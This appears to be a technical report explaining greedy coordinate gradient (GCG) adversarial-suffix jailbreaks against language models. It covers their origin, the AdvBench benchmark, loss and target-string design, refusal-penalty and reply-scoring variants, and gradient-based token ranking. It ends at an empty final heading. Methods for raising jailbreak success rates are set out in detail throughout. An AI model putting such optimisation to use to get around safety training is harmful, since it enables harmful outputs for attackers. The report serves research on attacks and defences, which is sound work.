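# Greedy coordinate gradient search for adversarial suffixes on language models

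## Language models, refusals and attacks by added text

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a search algorithm that finds short strings of text to add to a request so that a language model begins to answer it despite being trained to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues published it in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The string is called a suffix because it usually follows the request, and it tends to look like a random mix of word fragments, punctuation and computer code. The search requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so it runs on models that anyone can download. Some of the suffixes also work on commercial chatbots whose weights are secret.

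### Tokens, probabilities and embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The set of tokens it can handle is its vocabulary. Meta's Llama models, which appear throughout the work on GCG, have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cat sat on the" it might give "mat" a probability of 0.3, "sofa" 0.1 and "parliament" almost nothing. A program then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

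Longer passages follow by multiplication. The probability of a three-token continuation a, b, c is

p(a, b, c) = p(a) · p(b | a) · p(c | a, b)

where every factor also depends on the text that came before. GCG works on a quantity of this kind. It tries to raise the probability of one chosen opening, the target string, which might be "Sure, here is". Anyone who holds the weights can compute that probability directly, without waiting for the model to produce the opening of its own accord.

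The same numbers yield perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) )

If every token in a text had a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity would be 10, as if each token were picked from ten equally likely options. A random-looking suffix has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so perplexity is an obvious thing for a filter to check.

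The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Mathematically, a token is a one-hot vector, which has a one at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a large matrix selects the token's embedding. Kolter (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, noted that real software skips the multiplication and looks up the embedding directly. Only the choice of token is discrete, since all the arithmetic after the lookup is smooth.

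### The chat template and refusal training

A chatbot user's message is only part of the text the model receives. Software wraps the message in a chat template, which typically consists of a system prompt with the developer's general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's words, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out that users can write anything inside their own message but cannot change the markers or the earlier conversation, so they never control the last tokens before the reply. Some earlier work had assumed control over those tokens, which makes an attack much easier. A GCG suffix has to work without that control because it is part of the user's message.

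Refusals come from a second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it harmful. They then fine-tune the model on smaller, more specialised data. Instruction tuning uses tasks paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback favours outputs that people have preferred. The fine-tuning examples include harmful requests paired with a polite refusal. Kolter observed that a few such examples have a large effect, since the model generalises from them to harmful requests it wasn't trained on. This works well for ordinary use, but Kolter complained that the knowledge from pretraining is still there and that the developers have "plastered over it".

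In the same month as the GCG paper, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two reasons in *Jailbroken* why safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, for instance by asking for a reply that begins agreeably. The second is mismatched generalisation, which means that pretraining covers kinds of text that safety training does not. GCG relies on competing objectives, since its target string is an agreeable opening.

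### Small changes to images, whole swaps in text

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as an input modified so that a machine learning model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. It defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a user tries to get round restrictions on the model's outputs. For years, adversarial examples were mostly images, and jailbreaks were mostly written by hand. GCG generates jailbreaks using methods developed for adversarial examples.

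Those methods use the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the output changes as each input number rises slightly. For a small step, changing all the numbers in proportion to their slopes raises the output fastest, and stepping the opposite way lowers it fastest.

Images are well suited to gradient-based attacks because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. A pixel's brightness can go from 0.500 to 0.502, and many changes of that size can make a classifier label a pig as some unrelated object while a person still sees the same pig. According to NIST, two groups independently discovered this use of gradients in 2013. Text can't be changed this gradually, since an attacker can replace the token "cat" with "dog" but can't move a small fraction of the way between them. An attacker could instead make small changes to the embeddings, which Zou and colleagues found almost trivially easy,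 but the changed embeddings match no real tokens, and a public chatbot accepts only text. The attacker therefore has to search over replacements of whole tokens. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing a token because it describes tiny steps.

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, which in the GCG literature means access to the model's weights. NIST defines the term more strictly, requiring that the attacker also know the training data, and calls an attacker who has only the weights "gray-box". This report uses the looser definition. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the replies.

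Just before GCG, attacks that altered text were working poorly. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested two existing search methods, which could alter up to 30 tokens in a user's message to make a model emit a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The better method succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, when its tokens came after the question. It succeeded 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna, a chat model that had gone through safety fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues argued that the low rate was not good evidence of Vicuna's robustness, because the search methods also failed on test cases built so that a working input was guaranteed to exist. Attacks that altered images, by contrast, easily succeeded on models that accept both pictures and text. They conjectured that a better text search would do the same to text-only models.

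### The publication in July 2023

The first version of the GCG paper is dated July 28, 2023, about a month after the June study, and names four researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a San Francisco non-profit) and the Bosch Center for AI. Zou, Wang and colleagues' project page, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, also lists Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, the first two names on the June study.

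According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group had been attacking Meta's openly released chatbot when Zifan Wang decided to try the method on ChatGPT, and it worked. Handwritten jailbreaks took effort to devise, and companies could often patch them one at a time, but an automatic method could generate new ones almost without limit.

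Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that they told three of the companies, all but Meta, earlier in the week of publication, which left little time to do more than block particular strings. The researchers released the method and the code in full, arguing that the technique was simple, that similar techniques had already been published, and that any determined team would have found it. Metz reported that they withheld some of the suffixes.

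Willison (2023), in the link-blog entry *27th July 2023*, pasted one of the published strings into ChatGPT and found that it worked as described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told Metz that they were working on stronger safeguards, and none of them disputed the finding. Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin professor who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer". Matt Fredrikson, one of its authors, granted in his university's announcement that the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable text "may not be especially severe" for the moment. His concern was that attackers might hijack autonomous systems.

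The paper also contributed to the debate about openly released weights. *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, from the Center for AI Safety, which was involved in the work, counted the attack as a further risk of Meta's decision to let anyone download its models, because the search uses an open model and the results carry over to closed ones. Metz reported Meta's position that openness speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. Both points can be true of GCG, since outside researchers could study the weakness only because they had access to weights. By the authors' own count, more than 400 other works cited the paper within a year.

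### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, to measure the attack. One part has 500 harmful strings, including threats, slurs and false claims, and the attacker has to make the model output a given string word for word. The other has 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, and any reply that makes a reasonable attempt at the instruction counts as a success. The main measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of test cases on which the attack succeeds. A simple comparison is enough to check the strings, but Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the behaviours might need human judgement, so the success rate for behaviours depends on who or what judges the replies.

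The strings should be harder to produce than the behaviours. They run from 3 to 44 tokens, with an average of 16, and the attack must get every token right. If a suffix raises each token of a 16-token string to a probability of 0.9, a reply drawn at random from the model's probabilities matches the whole string only about 19 per cent of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). At 0.99 per token, the figure is 85 per cent. For a behaviour, many different replies would count as success. The search only needs to secure a compliant opening, because the model usually continues to comply after that.

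The results support this for one model but not the other, based on the first 100 items of each part with a new search for each item.

| Model | Exact strings | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 56% |

The scores for strings and behaviours on Llama-2 may be similar because the set-ups differed. The search controlled the entire user message for the strings, but only a suffix for the behaviours. The harmful request remained readable before that suffix, and refusal training is most effective when the request is visible.

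AdvBench has weaknesses that affect every result computed on it. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours themselves, then had a version of Vicuna without safety training generate the rest, ten at a time, from five sampled examples, a method likely to produce repetition. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the 520 behaviours in the released file and found that more than 45 per cent were near-identical to another entry at a similarity threshold of 0.95. More than 11 per cent were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent of the entries were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A hundred behaviours from this set are therefore equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Golchin and Wetter also objected to the wording, which names crimes far more bluntly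 than a real attacker would. Researchers still use the set. *ALTSTEER*, an August 2026 paper on replacing flat refusals with constructive alternatives, lists it among its test data.

### The search in outline

GCG starts from a suffix of placeholder tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks. For each position, it uses a gradient to list replacement tokens that seem likely to make the target string more probable. It then runs the model on a few hundred altered suffixes, each with one token swapped for an entry from those lists, and measures the target string's actual probability. It keeps the best suffix and repeats the procedure, for 500 rounds in the original experiments.

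## The target string and the loss

GCG compares suffixes by a single number, the target loss. It is the negative log probability of the target string given the full input. Write s for the suffix, x for the rest of the input and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the target string. Then

L(s) = −log p(t₁ | x, s) − log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x, s, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The logarithms are natural, and lower is better for the attacker. Suppose the target string has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is

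−ln 0.01 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.9 ≈ 4.605 + 0.693 + 0.105 ≈ 5.4

The first token accounts for about 85 per cent of the loss of 5.4. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the loss as much as making the second token certain. The chance that a randomly drawn reply begins with the whole string is e^(−5.4) ≈ 0.0045. Once the loss falls below 0.69, the model is more likely than not to produce the string.

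Scoring a suffix takes little compute because the attacker feeds the target tokens to the model along with the input, and one pass yields the probability of every target token. The second token's probability is therefore conditional on the first, even if the model would almost never generate that first token.

### Why the target repeats the request

If a chatbot is trained to refuse questions about baking, the target string for the request "Tell me how to bake bread" might be "Sure, here is how to bake bread:". Zou and colleagues chose this form over a longer and a shorter alternative.

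The longer target string is a complete bread recipe. It would require one exact wording, although many other recipes would also answer the request and the model might assign some of them a far higher probability. It would also fit only the bread request, whereas Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that work on many requests.

The shorter target is the word "Sure" alone. In attacks that altered images, targeting the first token had often been enough. In text, however, a suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. Zou and colleagues give the example "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which leads the model to agree and tell a joke. Adding "here is how to bake bread" to the target rules this out, since a joke is unlikely to start with those words. This longer target leaves the rest of the answer open, and a program can build one like it from almost any request.

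The choice rests on a short argument. A suffix can force the opening. A model that has opened with agreement tends to carry on and comply. Therefore a suffix with a low target loss should produce compliance. Splitting the probability of compliance by how the reply begins shows what the argument assumes:

P(comply) = P(opening) · P(comply | opening) + P(other start) · P(comply | other start)

The target loss measures only the probability that the model produces the target opening. Zou and colleagues' exact-string results on Vicuna were good evidence that a suffix can force an opening. To explain why the model would then comply, they offered the intuition that the opening switches it into a "mode" in which it goes on to answer. Whether it does depends on how the developers trained the model.

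### How deep refusal training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a reason to expect the model to continue answering after the target string. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and ran the answers through a chat model and the pretrained model it came from. At each token, they measured how far the two models' predictions diverged. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which showed that safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

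The extreme case is easy to write down. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer and h₂ stands for everything after it,

p(h₁, h₂ | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂ | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product to zero by bringing the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at one. A model trained this way refuses every harmful question a tester asks, but it complies if something gets it past the first token.

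Real models come fairly close to this. Pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. The chat version gave no harmful replies when asked directly. When they started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42 per cent of the time, and this rose to 57 per cent with the first forty tokens.

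Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little to penalise.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples of that unnatural kind, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The five-token test now succeeded about 3 per cent of the time. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 66 to 19 per cent, which supports the idea that GCG depends on shallow training. But GCG still succeeded much more often than the five-token test. A suffix stays in the input while the model writes its whole reply, so it can affect later tokens as well as the opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many GCG suffixes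 raised the success rate even when the reply already began with agreement.

Newer training methods can suppress unsafe tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this suppression at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one. An agreeable opening probably does less to make models trained this way give an unsafe answer.

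### When a low loss fails

A low loss does not even guarantee that the model will begin its reply with the target string. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, plotted the losses of the suffixes GCG tried for one request on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes with lower losses were more likely to succeed, but some low-loss suffixes failed and many with higher losses worked. When low-loss suffixes failed, the first token of the target had a much higher loss than the others, and the model opened with a word such as "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

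For example, suppose the target string has 20 tokens. With one suffix, the first token has a probability of 0.01 and the other nineteen have 0.99 each, for a total loss of about 4.8. With another suffix, all twenty tokens have a probability of 0.75, and the loss is about 5.8. GCG ranks the first suffix higher, although the model will hardly ever begin with "Sure" when given it. With the second suffix, always picking the most probable token produces the whole target string.

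Liao and Sun next tried every suffix that GCG had tested along the way, instead of only the one with the lowest loss. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 77 per cent of 30 requests harmfully, up from 20 per cent, according to a keyword check (a search for stock refusal phrases) combined with a classifier. The higher figure counts a request as broken if any one of many thousands of suffixes works. GCG therefore passes over successful suffixes, but an attacker would still have to test them to identify them. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled 50 suffixes at regular intervals during a run and also found that the most successful suffix was not the one with the lowest loss.

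The other kind of failure occurs after the target string. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows a reply that starts with the target string and then refuses. The target loss doesn't measure this because it has no term for tokens after the target string.

To measure how common such failures are, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, detailed and faithful to the request. In the baking example, an incomplete reply would announce the recipe and stop, and an unfaithful one might explain how to model a loaf in clay. The table gives the breakdown for 20-token suffixes in their main experiment, which used a judge model (a language model that reads each reply and classifies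 the attack as a success or failure).

| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The success rates are similar, but the attacks fail in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refuses outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refuses but gives answers of little use to the attacker. In the hand-labelled replies, a lower loss meant fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also inserted the target string directly as the start of the reply, which amounts to a loss of zero. This eliminated refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's.

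This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a low loss means compliance. It seems to conflict with the 42 to 57 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured on Llama-2, but they supplied the first tokens of a real harmful answer, which commit the model to much more than "Sure, here is how to bake bread:" does. Zhu and colleagues were also stricter about what they counted.

### Better target strings

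The simplest remedy is to change the target string and keep the loss. Jia and colleagues insert a phrase after "Sure" in which the model describes its own output as harmful, then continue with "here is" and the request as before. They argue that the plain opening gives the search too little guidance. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this change alone raised the success rate from 54 to 82 per cent over 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by a keyword check, a judge model and finally people. The average number of iterations rose from 510 to 955, because it is harder to make the model produce a longer and stranger string. Their complete method compensates by starting from a better suffix and changing several tokens at once.

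Zhu and colleagues choose the opening separately for each model and request. Llama-3 usually begins an answer with "Here" rather than "Sure", and deleting "Sure" from the target strings gave lower losses and more successes. Their full procedure scores candidate openings by how probable they already are under the model and by how often the model continues them into a complete answer. The second score estimates P(comply | opening) in the equation above, which the original choice of target string assumes is high. With one chosen opening per request, the success rate rose from 13 to 55 per cent on Llama-3 and from 11 to 42 per cent on Gemma-2. The same judge model helped choose the openings and counted the successes, which could inflate the measured success rates, but they report relative gains under three other judges as well.

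### The first token, then the rest

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, address the stubborn first token. The ordinary loss gives every target token equal weight, so a swap that helps several easy tokens can win over one that helps the difficult first one. Their method, DeGCG, starts with a loss that has only one term:

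L_first(s) = −log p(t₁ | x, s)

After this stage, the method switches to the loss on the whole string. Within 100 steps, the first token's loss was close to zero, while under ordinary GCG it was still above 10, a probability of less than one in 20,000. Few attacks succeeded at that point, which fits the objection that "Sure" alone leaves the subject open. The success rate rose to its highest level over the next 100 steps, when the loss covered the full target string.

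Liu and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on many requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours with its own judge model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two-stage method succeeded on 39.0 per cent of the test requests, against 19.5 per cent for ordinary GCG with the same total number of steps. A variant, i-DeGCG, alternates between the two losses every few dozen steps. The paper's abstract reports 39.0 per cent for i-DeGCG, but the results tables list that figure for the two-stage method and 37.7 per cent for i-DeGCG. At this suffix length, most of the gain therefore seems to come from dealing with the first token early rather than from alternating between losses. With suffixes of 100 tokens, i-DeGCG reached 52.2 per cent and ordinary GCG 43.4 per cent.

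DeGCG makes the opening easier to obtain. It does nothing specific about a model that gives the opening and then refuses.

### Penalising refusals

To address that failure, Zhou and colleagues add a loss term that lowers the probability of common refusal phrases in the text that follows. They reason that refusals are easier to list than the many possible harmful answers. They also give the early target tokens more weight.

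Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, place the penalty directly after the opening. They first collect a few refusals from the model itself. If t is the target string and r one of these refusals, their loss is

L₁(s) = −log p(t | x, s) + α · log p(r | x, s, t)

The first term is the ordinary target loss. The second falls as the refusal becomes less likely to follow the target string. Xu and colleagues set α, the constant that balances the two terms, to 0.2. A small weight makes sense because log p(r) has no lower limit and could otherwise outweigh the target loss. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by penalizing refusal phrases with −log(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does.

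Once the reply begins with the target string, the search moves to a second loss:

L₂(s) = −log p(t | x, s) + β · log p(c | x, s, t)

Here c is the text the model currently writes after the opening. If c is still harmless, the penalty pushes the search away from it. The loss contains no example of a better answer, so the search may replace one useless continuation with another. If the model starts refusing again for several steps in a row, the method switches back to L₁.

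In one comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same kind of fixed starting suffix for both, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92 per cent of requests and the complete method of Jia and colleagues on 68 per cent. TAO-Attack also ranks candidate tokens differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the loss. Xu and colleagues separated the two effects better in an ablation that changed one component at a time. With the new ranking and a target string in the style of Jia and colleagues, the success rate was 65 per cent. Replacing that string with the refusal penalty raised the success rate to 100 per cent and cut the average number of iterations from 620 to 261. Adding the second loss cut the average by only another 18 iterations, and each iteration in that stage took longer.

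The same ablation casts some doubt on the benefit of the longer target strings. Ordinary GCG with such a string reached 55 per cent, far below the 82 per cent that Jia and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues argue that asking a model to call its own output harmful conflicts with its safety training. The set-ups differ, so the two figures don't establish how much the longer string helps, but the refusal penalty did better than the longer string in the one experiment that compares them directly.

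### Scoring whole replies

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reject one fixed opening as a proxy for a successful attack. In one of their examples, GCG made Gemma 1.1 7B begin with the target string more than 60 per cent of the time, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. They also saw replies that refused in the first sentences but answered the request later.

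Their objective is the expected score of a reply y that the model itself generates:

maximise E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from p(y | x, s)

R(y) is a judge model's estimate of how harmful the reply is. At each step the method collects a few replies, scores them, and favours suffixes that make the higher-scoring replies more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. This calculation uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. In practice the method keeps the original target string among the replies, because the model's own replies are nearly all refusals at the start of a search.

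On HarmBench, GCG's success rate rose from 35 to 73 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 56 per cent on Llama 2 7B. The same judge was used to guide the search and to count the successes, so some of the gain could come from replies that suit this judge. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem of that kind in a random sample of replies.

### Models that reason before answering

All these losses are simplest to compute when the answer begins right after the user's message. Some models first write a passage of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. If z stands for that passage, the probability of the target string at the start of the answer becomes

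p(t | x, s) = Σ p(z | x, s) · p(t | x, s, z)

with the sum taken over every possible passage. Nobody can compute this sum exactly. An attacker could sample a few passages and average over them, but every change to the suffix also changes which passages are likely, and generating them costs far more than the single pass that ordinary GCG needs.

The attacker could instead put the target string at the start of the reasoning, where computing the loss takes as little compute as before. But the model then generates a long stretch of text before it answers and could switch to refusing along the way, so P(comply | opening) may be much lower. Scoring whole replies avoids the choice of where to put the target string, but it requires generating the reasoning each time.

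## Ranking token swaps with a gradient

GCG lowers the attacker's chosen loss by swapping one token at a time, but there are too many possible swaps to test them all. With 20 suffix positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every swap would take about 640,000 runs of the model. The standard attack makes 512 tests in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, according to *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). One exhaustive round would therefore take two and a half times as many model runs as the whole attack, so GCG needs a fast way to guess which swaps are worth testing.

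### A score for every token

The ranking relies on the one-hot vectors that select each token's embedding. If their zeros and ones are treated as ordinary numbers, the slope of the target loss can be computed with respect to every entry. The slope for token v at a given position shows how fast adding a little of v's embedding to the input there would change the loss.

All these slopes come from one calculation. A forward pass runs the model from the input to the loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back to the input, using the chain rule, and produces a vector G for each suffix position. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If E(v) is the embedding of token v, the token's score is

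g(v) = E(v) · G

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The one-hot gradient is the list of these scores for the whole vocabulary. Multiplying G by the embedding matrix gives all 32,000 scores for a position at once, and doing so for 20 positions gives all 640,000. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that this takes one forward and one backward pass, while testing the candidates takes a forward pass for each. Almost all of GCG's running time therefore goes into the tests.

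To estimate the effect of a complete swap, GCG assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the old embedding to the new one. Replacing token a with token v then changes the loss by approximately

(E(v) − E(a)) · G = g(v) − g(a)

Since g(a) is the same for every replacement at a given position, it doesn't affect the ranking there. GCG can sort the tokens by g(v) and keep the k lowest as that position's candidate pool. But g(a) differs between positions, so raw scores aren't comparable across positions, and a negative score alone doesn't mean that a swap should lower the loss. GCG avoids this problem by keeping a separate pool for each position.

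### HotFlip

Zou and colleagues took this use of the gradient from earlier work, including *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). *HotFlip* attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label for a story from world news, with 57 per cent confidence, to science and technology, with 95 per cent confidence.

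Ebrahimi and colleagues represented a flip from character a to character b as a vector with −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the one-hot gradient gives g(b) − g(a), the same estimate as above. They looked for the largest positive value because they wanted to raise the classifier's loss on the correct topic. They kept the g(a) term because they compared flips across the whole text.

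To find several flips that worked together, they used a beam search, which kept the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and recomputed the gradient for each. They chose flips by the gradient estimate, without measuring the exact loss for every alternative. The attack changed at most 10 per cent of a story's characters and fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the stories they tried, even when they required it to give the wrong answer with 90 per cent confidence.

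They had much less success with whole words. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct answer, so when attacking a review classifier they allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They found 41 working examples, 2 per cent of the reviews the classifier had got right. GCG has no such restriction because its suffix doesn't need to mean anything. That gives it far more tokens to choose from, but many have embeddings a long way from the current token's, where the estimate is least reliable.

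### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, x and y, and that the loss is

(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The lowest loss is zero, at (1, 1). The current token, A, is at (0, 0) and has a loss of 2. The slopes are 2(x − 1) and 2(y − 1), which both equal −2 at A, so G = (−2, −2). For a candidate at (x, y), the estimated change in loss is −2x − 2y. For token C, at (3, 1), the estimate is −6 − 2 = −8. The table lists five candidates in order of their estimates.

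| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (3, 1) | −8 | +2 | 4 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | −3 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| E | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| F | (−1, 0) | +2 | +3 | 5 |

According to the estimate, C should lower the loss from 2 to −6, which is impossible for a sum of squares. It actually doubles the loss to 4. The best swap is B, which ranks second. A search that always took the top-ranked token would choose C, while one that measured the true loss of the top two would find B without testing F. This is why GCG uses the gradient only to propose swaps, then chooses between them by measuring their true loss.

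The error in this example has a simple form. Multiplying out the squares gives the true change as

−2x − 2y + (x² + y²)

The gradient gives the first two terms but omits the bracketed one, which is the squared distance from A to the new token. The omitted term is 10 for C but only 0.25 for E.

Distance also affects the score, which depends on both how far away a token is and how closely its direction matches the steepest way down. D lies exactly in the steepest direction but ranks third because it is close to A, while C ranks first mainly because it is far away. Xu and colleagues criticise GCG for this, and some later variants change the scoring rule to correct it.

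### When the estimate is poor

For losses in general, the next term of the standard expansion in calculus shows what the estimate leaves out. If δ = E(v) − E(a) is the step from the old embedding to the new one,

true change = δ · G + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slopes change. Doubling the distance in the same direction doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term. If the loss had no curvature, the estimate would be exact at any distance, and C really would be the best swap in the example. GCG can't take a smaller step when the curvature is high, because the nearest real token may already be too far away.

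The effect of a token swap also depends on the tokens at other positions. Suppose two positions have embeddings p and q, each either 0 or 1, and the loss is (1 − p − q)². At p = q = 0, the loss is 1 and both slopes are −2. Changing either token reduces the loss to 0, but changing both leaves it at 1, even though the two estimated changes add up to −4. Once the first token has changed, the slope at the other position is 0, so the old score is out of date. GCG therefore recomputes the gradient in every round, as HotFlip's beam search did after every flip.

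Two swaps can also lower the loss only when made together. If the loss is (1 − pq)², both slopes are zero at p = q = 0, and changing one token leaves the loss at 1, but changing both lowers it to 0. The estimates for the single swaps are correct, and exact tests would confirm them, but they give a search that changes one token at a time no reason to try the pair.

### Evidence from language models

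Li, Li and colleagues ran GCG with a one-token suffix for 100 steps and, at every tenth step, compared the gradient's ranking of the 64 tokens in the candidate pool with their ranking by true loss. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.044 over 640 comparisons, about what two unrelated rankings might show by chance. It rose to 0.285 when they added a penalty for distant embeddings to the score, so distance seems to account for part of the gradient's poor ranking.

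The 0.044 figure applies only to the order of tokens within the pool, which GCG doesn't use because it draws from the pool at random. Whether the tokens in the pool are better than those outside it matters more. A ranking can be useful for choosing the pool even if it is useless for ordering the tokens inside it. In the worked example, the rank correlation between estimated and true changes is 0.4 for all five candidates but −0.2 without F, which was correctly left out of the pool.

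Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, also tested tokens from outside the pool. They were using GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Google's Gemma 2 2B, rather than to find adversarial suffixes. (A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept.) For 50 features, they tried new swaps in prompts from earlier searches. Among swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, a better rank hardly increased the chance of an improvement, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens evenly from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked tokens.

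This is more favourable to GCG than the rank correlation suggests. The search keeps only the best suffix in each batch, so one good candidate can make up for hundreds of poor ones. Cardoso and colleagues also found that the gradient undervalued many useful tokens. When they drew swaps from the tokens that the model itself considered likely, some of the improvements were very low in the gradient's ranking, and the tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting. The results may not carry over fully to refusals, because some features respond to a single word, which makes that word unusually hard to find.

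Shrinking the pool of candidate tokens also tests the ranking. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, observe that a pool of one token would be enough if the gradient were accurate. They compared GCG's usual settings of 256 tokens per position and 512 tests per step with a smaller search of 4 tokens and 20 tests. The table gives the share of 100 AdvBench requests for which the model produced the exact target string.

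| Model | 256 tokens, 512 tests | 4 tokens, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% | 54% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 73% |

The smaller search did worse on all three models, but it still often succeeded using about a twenty-fifth as many tests. Four tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would probably not do as well, although the comparison did not include random pools.

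Li, Guo and colleagues also investigated where in the model the gradient is a good guide. They changed suffix tokens at random on Llama-2-7B-Chat, recorded the loss and the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer), and checked whether the loss varied with how far the representations lay along the gradient. The correlation was above 0.8 for whole layers after the 14th, but very weak for the suffix tokens alone halfway through the model. The gradient is thus a fairly good guide to the later layers as a whole, but a poor one at the suffix positions, where GCG has to choose its swaps.

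### Whether the gradient is needed

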